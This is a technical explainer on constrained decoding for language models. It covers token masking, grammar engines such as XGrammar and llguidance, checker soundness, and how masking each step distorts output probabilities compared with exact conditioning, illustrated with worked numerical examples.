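# Constrained decoding for language models and how constraints reshape next-token distributions

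## Next-token distributions and the kinds of constraint placed on them

Constrained decoding methods control what a language model writes by changing the probabilities of its words as it writes them. A developer who needs an answer in a format that another program can read can block every continuation that would break the format. The idea is older than today's models, and *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) cites a 2006 paper by Tromble and Eisner for it. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make models act in line with human values and intentions, use related methods to favour safe or considerate replies. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) catalogues dozens of them. In every case, the text is drawn from different probabilities than the ones the model learned.

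### From scores to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are single tokens, but a twelve-word German title in the textbook splits into 27 tokens.

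The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w))

Here u(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and only four candidate words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Under this formula, adding s to one token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by exp(s). No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a program has to set a token's logit to minus infinity to rule it out.

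To produce text, the system picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write in the standard left-to-right form:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Generation stops when the model picks a special end token, and the probability of that choice is the last factor in the output's probability. Because the factors multiply, small changes compound, and raising each of fifty factors by 10% makes the whole output about 117 times as probable.

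The base distribution, written p, consists of the probabilities that a model assigns to single tokens or to whole outputs when nothing is constrained.

A decoding rule turns the probabilities into a choice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, with each token's probability as its chance of selection. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, so that values below 1 favour the likely tokens (at 0.5, "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59) and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, gives all other tokens zero and rescales the survivors to sum to one. (The "p" in the name is that threshold and has nothing to do with the base distribution.)

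Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because simpler rules failed on GPT-2, a 2019 model. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, repeated phrases in loops. Plain sampling produced incoherent text, which they attributed to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get picked often. Ordinary decoding therefore already departs from the base distribution, and top-p sets some probabilities to zero. But temperature and top-p depend only on the model's own probabilities, while a constraint applies a standard from outside the model.

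### Rules, scores and principles

The word "constraint" has three meanings in this literature. A hard constraint is a rule, such as a JSON schema, a grammar or a required word, that gives probability zero to any output that breaks it. A soft constraint is a score that makes some outputs more likely without forbidding the others. People also speak of constraining a model when they write a principle into its prompt, although this neither forbids outputs nor scores them.

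Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and wants the answer as a JSON object, a piece of text in which braces enclose named values, as in `{"capital": "Canberra"}`. In this example, only four tokens can open the reply: `Sure`, which begins a chatty preamble; `{`; `The`, which begins an ordinary sentence; and `{"`, a single token that combines a brace and a quotation mark. Their logits are the four from the textbook example. The table shows the probability of each opening token under the base distribution and under each kind of constraint. The last column is invented because its values would have to come from a real model, and the rest are calculated with simple arithmetic.

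| First token | Base distribution | Hard rule: valid JSON only | Soft score: +1 for a brace | Principle in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Sure` | 0.44 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| `{` | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| `The` | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| `{"` | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

**A hard rule sets probabilities to zero.** OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how this works in practice. A developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields the object must contain and the type of value in each. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid text and no other. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the others, setting their probability to zero. The allowed openings include `{` and `{"`, so in the table the probabilities of `Sure` and `The` become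 zero. The two remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one and keep their ratio of four to one.

The legal tokens change as the text grows. In OpenAI's example of an object with a field called "value", an opening brace is legal at the start but illegal once the text reads `{"val`. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding* uses an incremental parser, a program that takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the permitted next tokens. The paper sets out grammars for 14 language tasks, and in 13 of them the grammar depends on the input. For example, when the task is to decide which entity a name refers to, the grammar can allow only the candidates for that name.

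The method works with greedy decoding, beam search or sampling, though the order of masking and top-p truncation can matter. With a threshold of 0.4, top-p would keep only `Sure` from the base distribution, and applying the mask afterwards would remove it, leaving no tokens to choose from.

Some hard rules allow any first token except the end token. If the only rule is that the answer must contain the word "Canberra", and there is no limit on length, the mask only needs to block the end token until the word has appeared. An answer can also have a valid form and be false. `{"capital": "Sydney"}` satisfies the schema, and OpenAI warns developers that the values inside an object can still be wrong.

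**A soft score scales probabilities.** In the table, each of the two brace tokens gets a bonus of 1 on its logit. This multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, an operation known as tilting. `Sure` falls from 0.44 to 0.26. A bonus of 5 would push `Sure` and `The` down to about 1% between them, but no finite bonus would bring them to zero. With a bonus of 1, sampling would still start about a quarter of replies with `Sure`. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is now `{`, so the same bonus has the effect of a ban.

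A score can be as simple as a fixed bonus for braces. In alignment work, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like a text. Pan and colleagues describe ARGS and PAD, which use token-level rewards to steer a model as it generates text, and GenARM, which predicts a reward for each possible next token. Scores suit qualities such as politeness or harmlessness, which vary by degree and can't be written as a grammar.

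**A principle in the prompt makes the model compute new probabilities.** Suppose the developer adds the sentence "Write for a program: no commentary, no wasted space." The network then runs on a longer context and computes a new logit for every token. The last column shows one possible result. The prose openings almost disappear, and `{"` overtakes `{`, perhaps because compact JSON more often starts with the fused token. Neither the mask nor the flat bonus could have produced that reversal, because both leave the ratio between the two brace tokens unchanged. However, a principle guarantees nothing about the new probabilities. `Sure` still has a 2% probability, and the developer can only find out what a principle does by running the model with it.

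The result is the principle-conditioned distribution. The user's request for JSON does not count as a constraint here because it is part of the context for every column, including the base distribution. Someone adds the principle to this context, usually in a system prompt, which the provider or developer places before the user's message. System prompts can be long; Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words, with instructions such as giving concise answers to very simple questions.

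A score can also come from a principle. CoCA, another method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, computes the logits with and without a safety prompt and amplifies the difference. Principle-guided decoding, covered in a later section, builds on the same comparison.

### How far the distribution moves

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the usual one is KL divergence, defined later. In the table, the hard rule moved 0.59 of the probability from the prose openings to the braces. In the last column, the same rule would move only 0.03, because the prompt has already shifted most of the probability to the braces. How far a rule pushes a model from its own distribution therefore depends on the model and the prompt as much as on the rule.

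### Changing the decoding or changing the model

None of these three interventions changes the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine which logits it produces for a given context. A mask or a score acts after the network has produced its logits. A prompt acts before, and Jurafsky and Martin write that "what changes is just the context and the activations in the network." Removing the mask, score or prompt restores the base distribution.

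Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, changes the model's weights and so shifts the base distribution for every later prompt. Any mask or score then acts on the new distribution. OpenAI combined fine-tuning with masking in 2024. It first trained a version of GPT-4o to handle complicated schemas, and the model matched the required schema in 93% of cases on OpenAI's benchmark, compared with less than 40% for the older GPT-4. Adding the mask raised the figure to 100%.

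Fine-tuning requires training data and a training run for each new task, while masking requires access to the full next-token distribution at every step. OpenAI's interface did not provide that access in 2023, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding* excluded OpenAI's models. The large providers have since built masking into their own services.

### Where constrained decoding is in use

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes constrained decoding as a standard feature of current Claude models. It applies to JSON replies and to tool calls, which are a model's requests to other software, such as a request to search for flights. For tool calls, Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls the technique "grammar-constrained sampling". OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes schemas for the same two purposes, and Google's *Structured outputs* recommends them for extracting data, classifying text and preparing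 inputs for tools. People who run open models on their own machines can use vLLM, a program for serving models. According to its *Structured Outputs*, vLLM relies on two separate grammar engines, xgrammar and guidance.

Hard constraints and prompts often act together. When a developer supplies a schema, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the format, so the mask applies to probabilities that have already shifted towards valid JSON. The grammar constrains the final reply but not the model's preliminary thinking. The reply can still break the schema, because a safety refusal takes precedence over it and a reply that reaches its length limit may stop before the object is complete.

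## Masking forbidden tokens and renormalising the rest

All of these services repeat the same procedure for every token of a reply. A program called the grammar engine reads the text so far and returns a mask, a list with 0 for each token that may come next and minus infinity for every other token. The sampler adds the mask to the network's logits before the softmax. After the sampler picks a token, the engine updates its record of the text.

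### One decoding step

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write the result as the softmax of the logits plus the mask. Because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the forbidden tokens drop out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which leaves:

q(v | s) = p(v | s) / α(s) if v is in A(s), and 0 otherwise

α(s) = Σ p(a | s), summed over every token a in A(s)

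Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, A(s) is the set of allowed next tokens, p is the base distribution and q is the masked distribution. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use the term "feasible mass" for α(s), the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at this step.

Suppose a model's base distribution for the first token of a reply gives `Sure` 0.70, `{` 0.05, `[` 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.22. The format allows only `{` and `[`, so the feasible mass is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Dividing each allowed token's probability by this mass gives `{` 0.05 / 0.08 = 0.625 and `[` 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375.

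Masking and renormalising multiplied the probabilities of both remaining tokens by 12.5, so the odds between them are still five to three. The odds between any two allowed tokens stay the same because α(s) cancels when one probability is divided by the other. This applies only within a step, and the next section shows how the odds between whole outputs can change.

A sampler could reach the same probabilities without a mask by drawing from the base distribution until it drew a bracket. With a feasible mass of 0.08, that would take 12.5 draws on average. *LLGuidance* (Moskal, Nori and colleagues) describes a version of this loop that deletes each failed token so it can't be drawn again. In the worst case the loop runs through the whole vocabulary, and the network can't start on the next token until it finishes. A mask avoids this delay because the CPU can compute it while the GPU is still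 computing the logits. The engine then has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds per token to compute the mask, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests.

Feasible mass varies a good deal from step to step. It was 0.41 in the previous section's table of opening tokens. Reddy and colleagues plot it for a small algebra question whose answer had to be a JSON object with one field. It stayed below 0.53 throughout and was near zero for the first few tokens, where the unconstrained model would most likely have written prose. Often the format allows only one token, such as the colon after a field name. That token then gets probability 1, however low its base probability, which equals the feasible mass. A later section converts small feasible mass into a penalty in bits.

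### Temperature, top-p and the order of operations

Applying temperature before or after masking gives the same final distribution, because dividing minus infinity by a positive temperature still gives minus infinity, and the allowed logits are divided by the same number either way. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling, the odds between the brackets go from 5:3 to 25:9, and the probability of `{` after masking rises from 0.625 to 0.735. The feasible mass does depend on the temperature, so a reported value means little without it. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the base distribution before masking raises the probability of `Sure` so much that the two brackets together fall from 8% to less than 0.7%.

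The order of masking and top-p matters (see the previous section). In this example, applying top-p first with a threshold of 0.7 would keep only `Sure`, so no legal token would remain after masking. If the mask is applied first, the two brackets have renormalised probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and top-p keeps both.

Applying top-p first can also remove tokens that the format allows, which is harder to notice because the output is still valid. At a threshold of 0.74, top-p keeps only `Sure` and `{`, provided that no token except `Sure` is likelier than `{`. The mask then removes `Sure` and leaves `{` with a probability of 1, so `[` cannot be sampled.

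### From required words to parsers

The first neural systems of this kind aimed instead to force particular words into a translation. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, wanted translators to be able to require a term or a correction. Ordinary beam search keeps a short list of the best partial translations. Grid beam search keeps a separate list for each number of required tokens covered so far, and returns the best finished translation from the list that covers them all. It does not mask and rescale probabilities. It also gets slow with many required words, since each required token adds another list.

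Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, divided one fixed-size list among the groups, so the amount of computation no longer grew with the number of required words. They also blocked the end-of-sentence token until a translation contained every required word. The search was good at placing a required word naturally, even when the word was wrong. Given a German sentence about a high-ranking member from Berlin and the required word "Hamburg", it produced a fluent English sentence about a high-ranking member from Hamburg.

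Formats need a different check, because a single misplaced token can make the whole output invalid. Researchers expressed format rules as finite automata in 2019 and as tree-shaped lookup tables in 2021, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) attached a parser to T5, a general-purpose model they had fine-tuned to write SQL database queries. At each step, PICARD keeps the few most probable tokens for each partial query and sets the scores of those that fail its checks to minus infinity. The strictest checks compare the query with the database, so PICARD can reject a query that asks for a column its table does not have.

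Without PICARD, 12% of the queries from the largest T5 model failed to run. With it, the search ended without finding a valid query in 2% of cases. PICARD truncates before it checks, as in the top-p example where no tokens were left, but Scholak and colleagues don't say whether this caused the remaining failures. The number of tokens it kept made almost no difference to the largest model's accuracy. Checking only finished queries helped much less than checking every token.

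PICARD checked only a handful of candidate tokens, which kept the slowdown small, at 3.1 seconds per query compared with 2.5 without it. Later engines cover the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, and most of their design goes into avoiding a separate check for each token.

### Compiling a rule into masks

In *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) define allowed tokens in terms of bytes. An ordinary token is allowed if the text so far, followed by the token's bytes, can still be completed into a string in the language that the grammar defines. The stop token is allowed only if the text so far is already in that language. After `{"capital": "Canb`, for example, `erra` is allowed and the stop token is not.

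For simple patterns, an engine can work out all the masks in advance. A regular expression is a notation for a pattern, such as `[0-9]+` for one or more digits. Software can convert it into a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them on each character. Some states are accepting, which means the text may end there. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. A token is valid if its characters lead to a live state.

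Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, run every token through the automaton from every starting state before generation begins, and store the valid tokens for each state. Finding the mask during generation then takes one lookup, however large the vocabulary is. Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, only `A` is forbidden. If the model picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` remain valid. If the model picks `1` instead, the mask doesn't change. The method became the basis of Outlines, an open-source library. In one demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth and allowed only four-digit years starting with 19. It answered 1952, which fits the pattern, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

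JSON needs more than a finite automaton, because objects can contain other objects to any depth and the engine has to track which brackets are still open. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting, and a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can recognise it. The automaton adds an entry to the stack when it enters a nested structure and removes the entry when it leaves. Because the stack can grow without limit, there are infinitely many combinations of state and stack, and no engine can store a mask for each.

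Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar* that the validity of most tokens depends only on the top entry of the stack, so XGrammar checks those tokens in advance. The exceptions are tokens that run past the end of the current structure. For instance, `]}` is valid if the array it closes sits directly inside an object, but not if the array sits inside another array. With a JSON grammar and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, only 1,134 tokens depended on the rest of the stack. XGrammar rules out most of these too, using what can follow each structure in the grammar, which leaves 120 to check during generation.

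### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

The token `]}` is awkward because it covers two grammar symbols at once. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses pieces chosen for their frequency in ordinary text, without regard to any grammar. Willard and Louf give the example of a short Python function, `def foo(): pass`, which a model might write as `d`, `ef`, `f`, `oo(`, `):`, a space and `pass`. The keyword `def` is split across two tokens, while `oo(` finishes the function's name and opens its argument list. After `def f`, a parser that accepted only whole words would treat `f` as the complete name and reject `oo(`.

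The same text can also correspond to several token sequences. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding* notes that `[[[` may be one token, three tokens, or a double bracket and a single one. The system rewrote its grammars in terms of tokens and handled this ambiguity by adding spaces between the brackets, a fix the paper describes as unprincipled. Some tokens hold only part of a character, since many accented letters and most non-Latin ones take up several bytes.

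Newer engines deal with these problems by checking tokens byte by byte. XGrammar's automaton moves one byte at a time, so a token can stop in the middle of a word or continue into the next structure. The engine llguidance, which Moskal and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same opening bytes share a branch. In their example, the engine needs only six byte checks to test twelve tokens against the rule `[0-9]+`. The byte `a` fails, so the engine rejects `a`, `ab`, `an`, `and` and `ant` together. It accepts `1`, `10`, `103` and `108`, but the byte `e` fails after `1`, so it rejects `1e`, `1e1` and `1e2` together.

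For larger grammars, llguidance first uses regular expressions to group bytes into words and punctuation, which takes little compute, and calls the full parser for only 0.1% to 1% of token checks. Moskal and colleagues report about 50 microseconds per mask on their own benchmark of difficult JSON schemas, well within the time budget. OpenAI had adopted the engine for its Structured Outputs by May 2025.

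Outlines and XGrammar prepare masks for every state of the grammar before generation starts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, found this too slow for AI agents, whose requests may list hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. XGrammar-2 computes most masks only when they are first needed, and reuses them wherever two grammars share a part. It lets the model write freely until an opening tag names a tool, then switches to that tool's grammar.

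Speed still depends on the grammar. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always give the same mask, but the work per token can stay constant for one and grow with the square of the text's length for the other. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that complex grammars made existing engines impractically slow. Compressing the vocabulary beforehand cut the delay by a factor of up to 75, and the hardest grammars then took roughly 1.2 to 2 times as long as unconstrained generation. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) merges the conditions for all tokens into one test of the stack, and the work this takes does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. Hua and colleagues handle grammars that change during generation, such as when a program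 declares a new variable that later lines may use. Their engine revises its record of the text instead of parsing it again from the start, which makes a typical update about 11 times faster.

### Sound and complete checkers

The formula for q takes the allowed set as given, but an engine may allow tokens that cannot lead to a valid output or block tokens that can. A checker is sound if it accepts only prefixes of valid outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. *ChopChop* (2025) defines both properties, and also calls the decoding itself complete if every valid output has some chance of appearing. Top-p and greedy decoding can both make some valid outputs impossible, even when the checker is sound and complete.

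In the example with the two brackets, an unsound checker might let `Sure` through. The feasible mass would then appear to be 0.78, and about 90% of replies would start with a word that can't lead to valid JSON. *ChopChop* proves that decoding still never returns an invalid text if the check on finished texts is sound, even when the check on prefixes is not. After such a start, generation gets stuck or never reaches a point where it can legally stop.

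An incomplete checker might reject `[` by mistake, and every reply would start with `{`. Every reply would still be valid JSON, so nothing in the output would reveal the error. A later section covers a study of how incomplete checkers for program code affect correctness.

*Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that under greedy decoding, the masked and unmasked models produce the same tokens until the checker first rejects one. A complete checker never rejects a token of a valid output, so masking also leaves greedy outputs unchanged if they would have been valid without it. This guarantee does not extend to sampling, because rescaling changes the probabilities even when the most likely token is legal.

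*Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives computer-verified proofs that the checker accepts every text in the target language and that every prefix it allows can be extended to a complete text. Engine developers usually argue for these properties on paper.

Alpay and Senturk prove in two steps that masking works. Each allowed token leaves a text that some continuation can complete, and the stop token is legal only when the text is complete, so any output that ends with the stop token is valid. The proof does not show that the model will stop. Inside a quoted string, almost any character is legal, and a model can keep adding characters until it reaches its length limit. *Structural Automata* removes this risk by always keeping one verified completion of the current text in reserve and emitting a new token only after finding a completion that fits the remaining length.

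Even a perfect checker admits only what the format allows, so the model cannot refuse while the mask is on unless the format includes a refusal. The sample grammar from Moskal and colleagues therefore has a second branch that begins "Sorry, I can't help you".

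## Why masking each step differs from conditioning on the whole output

Even with a sound and complete checker, masking can leave the odds between two finished outputs far from the model's own.

### The exact conditional distribution

A developer can get valid output without any mask by letting the model write freely, checking the finished text and starting again if it breaks the rule. This procedure is rejection sampling on whole outputs, and its results follow the exact conditional distribution:

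p(x | E) = p(x) / p(E) if x is in E, and 0 otherwise

Here E is the set of valid outputs, and p(E) is the total probability that the base distribution gives them. The formula divides the probability of every valid output by p(E), so if one valid answer is three times as probable as another, it is still three times as probable after conditioning. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, note that no other distribution over the valid outputs preserves all of these ratios. The conditional distribution is therefore the natural target for anyone who wants a constraint to remove invalid outputs and change nothing else. However, if a wrong answer is valid and more probable than the right one, it stays more probable.

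Rejection sampling takes 1/p(E) attempts on average, so a format that the model satisfies once in a thousand tries requires generating about a thousand full texts. Masking takes only one attempt, but it samples from a different distribution.

### Seventeen valid strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that writes five bits, choosing 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts `00000` and any string that starts with 1, so 1 + 16 = 17 strings are valid. Their total probability, p(E), is 17/32, so the exact conditional distribution gives each valid string (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17, or about 0.059.

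At the first step, the mask allows both bits because either can begin a valid string, so the masked sampler picks 0 with probability 1/2. After a 0, the grammar allows only 0 at each of the four remaining steps, and renormalising raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. The sampler therefore produces `00000` with probability 1/2. After a 1, the mask removes nothing, so each of the other 16 valid strings keeps its base probability of 1/32.

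| String | Base distribution | Masked distribution | Exact conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00000` | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives `00000` and `10110` equal probability, but masking produces `00000` sixteen times as often.

### The correct next-token rule

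A sampler can draw from the exact conditional distribution one token at a time if it has one more quantity. The survival probability h(s) is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from the text s, ends in a valid output. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token v, given that the finished output will be valid. It is the probability of v, times the probability of a valid ending after v, divided by the probability of a valid ending from s:

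p(v | s, E) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

Here sv is the text s followed by v. Alpay and Senturk identify this rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction for conditioning a random process on a future event. The probabilities sum to one because h(s) is the average of h(sv) over all next tokens, weighted by p(v | s). A forbidden token has h(sv) = 0, so the rule already includes the mask.

Multiplying the rule over every step of a valid output gives the target probability, p(x)/p(E). The h in each step's numerator cancels the h in the next step's denominator, leaving p(x) multiplied by the last h and divided by the first. The last h is the survival probability of a finished valid output, which is 1, and the first is the survival probability at the start, which is p(E).

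In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 at the start. After a first 0, the model has to write four more zeros, so h is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. After a first 1, every ending is valid, so h is 1. The rule gives a first 0 a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 ÷ 17/32 = 1/17 and a first 1 the remaining 16/17. The masked probabilities are right from the second bit on, so correcting the first step corrects the whole distribution.

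Masking amounts to the same rule with h set to 1 for every allowed token. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) call the mask "a binary signal" in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. They build a stricter mask that allows a token only if some valid ending fits within the remaining length limit. This guarantees that the output finishes in time, but the mask still treats a token with a 1% chance of a valid ending like one with a 99% chance. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extend the rule to soft scores by replacing h with the expected score of the finished text.

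### When masking is exact

Written with a sum over the allowed tokens a in A(s), the correct rule is:

p(v | s, E) = p(v | s) h(sv) / Σ p(a | s) h(sa)

The masked distribution q is the same formula without the h terms. If h(sa) has the same value c for every allowed token a, c cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving q. Conversely, if the two distributions are equal, dividing one by the other shows that h(sv) equals Σ p(a | s) h(sa) / Σ p(a | s). This ratio does not depend on v, so h must be the same for all allowed tokens. Masking therefore matches the correct rule at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same survival probability. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves the same condition for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a cheap method draft several tokens for the main model to check.

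Masking a step gives the same next-token distribution as conditioning on a valid output if every allowed token leaves the model the same chance of a valid ending, even if that chance is only 3%. The two also match whenever the format allows only one token, however improbable that token was.

When survival probabilities differ, the same division shows by how much each token is off:

q(v | s) / p(v | s, E) = (average of h over the allowed tokens, weighted by q) / h(sv)

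The average lies between the lowest and the highest h, so masking cannot overstate or understate any allowed token by more than the highest divided by the lowest. Alpay and Senturk call this number the spread ratio, Γ. They derive a bound on the KL divergence at one step, where KL(a||b) is the average under a of log(a/b):

KL(q(· | s) || p(· | s, E)) ≤ log Γ(s)

Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens, also has an upper bound, the square root of ½ log Γ.

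The spread ratio Γ for the first bit in the example is 1 ÷ (1/16) = 16. Masking gives a first 0 a probability of 1/2, which is 8.5 times the target's 1/17 and within the limit of 16. The total-variation bound is 1.18, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. The bound is informative only when Γ is below about 7.4, so it suits constraints under which all allowed tokens have fairly similar chances of leading to a valid output.

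### From single steps to whole outputs

Each masked step divides the chosen token's base probability by the feasible mass at that step. Over a valid output x of n tokens, the divisions multiply:

q(x) = p(x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

Reddy and colleagues derive this formula, as do Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. The exact conditional distribution divides every valid output by the same p(E), while masking divides each one by the product of the feasible masses along its own path. Lipkin and colleagues put the two together:

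p(x | E) / q(x) = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) / p(E)

Masking produces an output too often if the product of its feasible masses is below p(E), and too rarely if the product is above p(E). Averaged over masked samples, the product equals p(E). For `00000`, the feasible masses are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, so the product is 1/16. For strings that start with 1, every mass is 1, so the product is 1. Each case makes up half of the masked samples, so the average product, and therefore p(E), is 17/32.

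Nguyen and colleagues point out that masking never lowers a valid output's probability below its base probability, because no feasible mass exceeds 1. In the example, `10110` stays at 1/32. Exact conditioning would raise it to 1/17, so a valid output can keep its full base probability under masking and still get only about half the probability that conditioning would give it.

The distortion can also reverse which of two valid outputs is more likely. Lipkin and colleagues describe a model that writes two letters, with `aa` and `ba` as the only valid strings. The model starts with `a` 90% of the time, but then writes another `a` only 1% of the time. If it starts with `b`, it continues with `a` 99% of the time. Without the mask, `aa` therefore has probability 0.009 and `ba` has probability 0.099. The mask removes nothing at the first step and forces an `a` at the second, so 90% of masked samples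 are `aa`, compared with 8.3% under the exact conditional distribution. Greedy decoding with the mask would always return `aa`, even though `ba` is eleven times as probable under the original model.

### What "easy" prefixes are

Reddy and colleagues write that masking can steer decoding toward "locally easy-to-project prefixes". This seems at first to contradict their formula, which gives the largest boost to outputs with low feasible mass, where the mask removes the most probability.

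The contradiction comes from two meanings of "easy". The prefix `0` is easy to complete under the mask, because the sampler takes the only legal continuation with certainty, but the unconstrained model would complete it validly only one time in sixteen. Masking favours prefixes like this, which are probable enough to be chosen but which the model would rarely finish correctly without the mask. If "easy" means that the model stays valid without the mask, with high feasible mass all along the path, the claim is backwards, because masking gives those outputs too little probability.

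Masking can introduce an error before the feasible mass drops. In the five-bit example, the whole error arises at the first step, where the feasible mass is 1. The four later steps each have a feasible mass of 1/2, but masking is exact there because only one bit is legal. Low feasible mass is often a sign that an earlier choice was poor. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) gives an example in ordinary prose. Under a rule that forbids words of more than five letters, the masked model writes "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allows "mortg" because it has five letters, but the next token must then end the word, so the natural continuation "age" is illegal.

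Low feasible mass does not distort the odds between valid outputs if they all share it. In the previous section, `{` and `[` together had a mass of 0.08 at the first step. Every valid output passes through that step, so this factor cancels when comparing them. Reddy and colleagues analyse a JSON object in which the grammar fixes every token except a single answer token. The low feasible masses of the opening tokens cancel too, because all valid outputs share those tokens. Masking and exact conditioning therefore give the same distribution over answers, unless the model's chance of closing the object correctly depends on the answer. When the distributions match, a wrong answer results from requiring the model to write JSON at that point, and exact conditioning would not help.

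When the feasible masses are small, the output is far from what the unconstrained model would have written. If the product of these masses also varies between possible outputs, the masked distribution is far from the exact conditional distribution too. The next section measures both differences.

### A language model and a search system

The five-bit grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model. The prompt asked for a binary string that ends with a 1. About 90% of the model's strings did without a constraint, but only 30% did when masking enforced the grammar. The model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as the first bit, so masked decoding produced a 0 first roughly half the time. The grammar then allowed only `00000`, which doesn't end with a 1.

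The 90% figure covers strings of any length, so it is not the exact conditional probability for this grammar. But the grammar contains eight strings that start and end with 1, and a sampler that followed the model's own probabilities would have produced them far more often than `00000`. The grammar was designed to make masked sampling fail, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary formats such as JSON.

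Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, found the same mismatch in generative retrieval, where a model writes a relevant document's identifier token by token and a mask allows only identifiers that exist in the collection. To separate the effect of the mask from the model's errors, they assumed a perfect model, which gives every possible identifier its true relevance, and applied it to a random collection.

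If all documents are equally relevant, the masked model gives the same probability to every possible first token, whether one document starts with it or ten. The correct probability is proportional to the number of documents that start with that token. For a vocabulary of k tokens and a collection of kʳ documents, Wu and colleagues prove that KL(p(· | E) || q) at the first step is at least about 0.05/kʳ⁻¹ when k is large. With 256 tokens, the bound is 0.05 for a collection of 256 documents and about 0.0002 for one of 65,536. Larger collections fill the branches more evenly, which brings the survival probabilities closer together.

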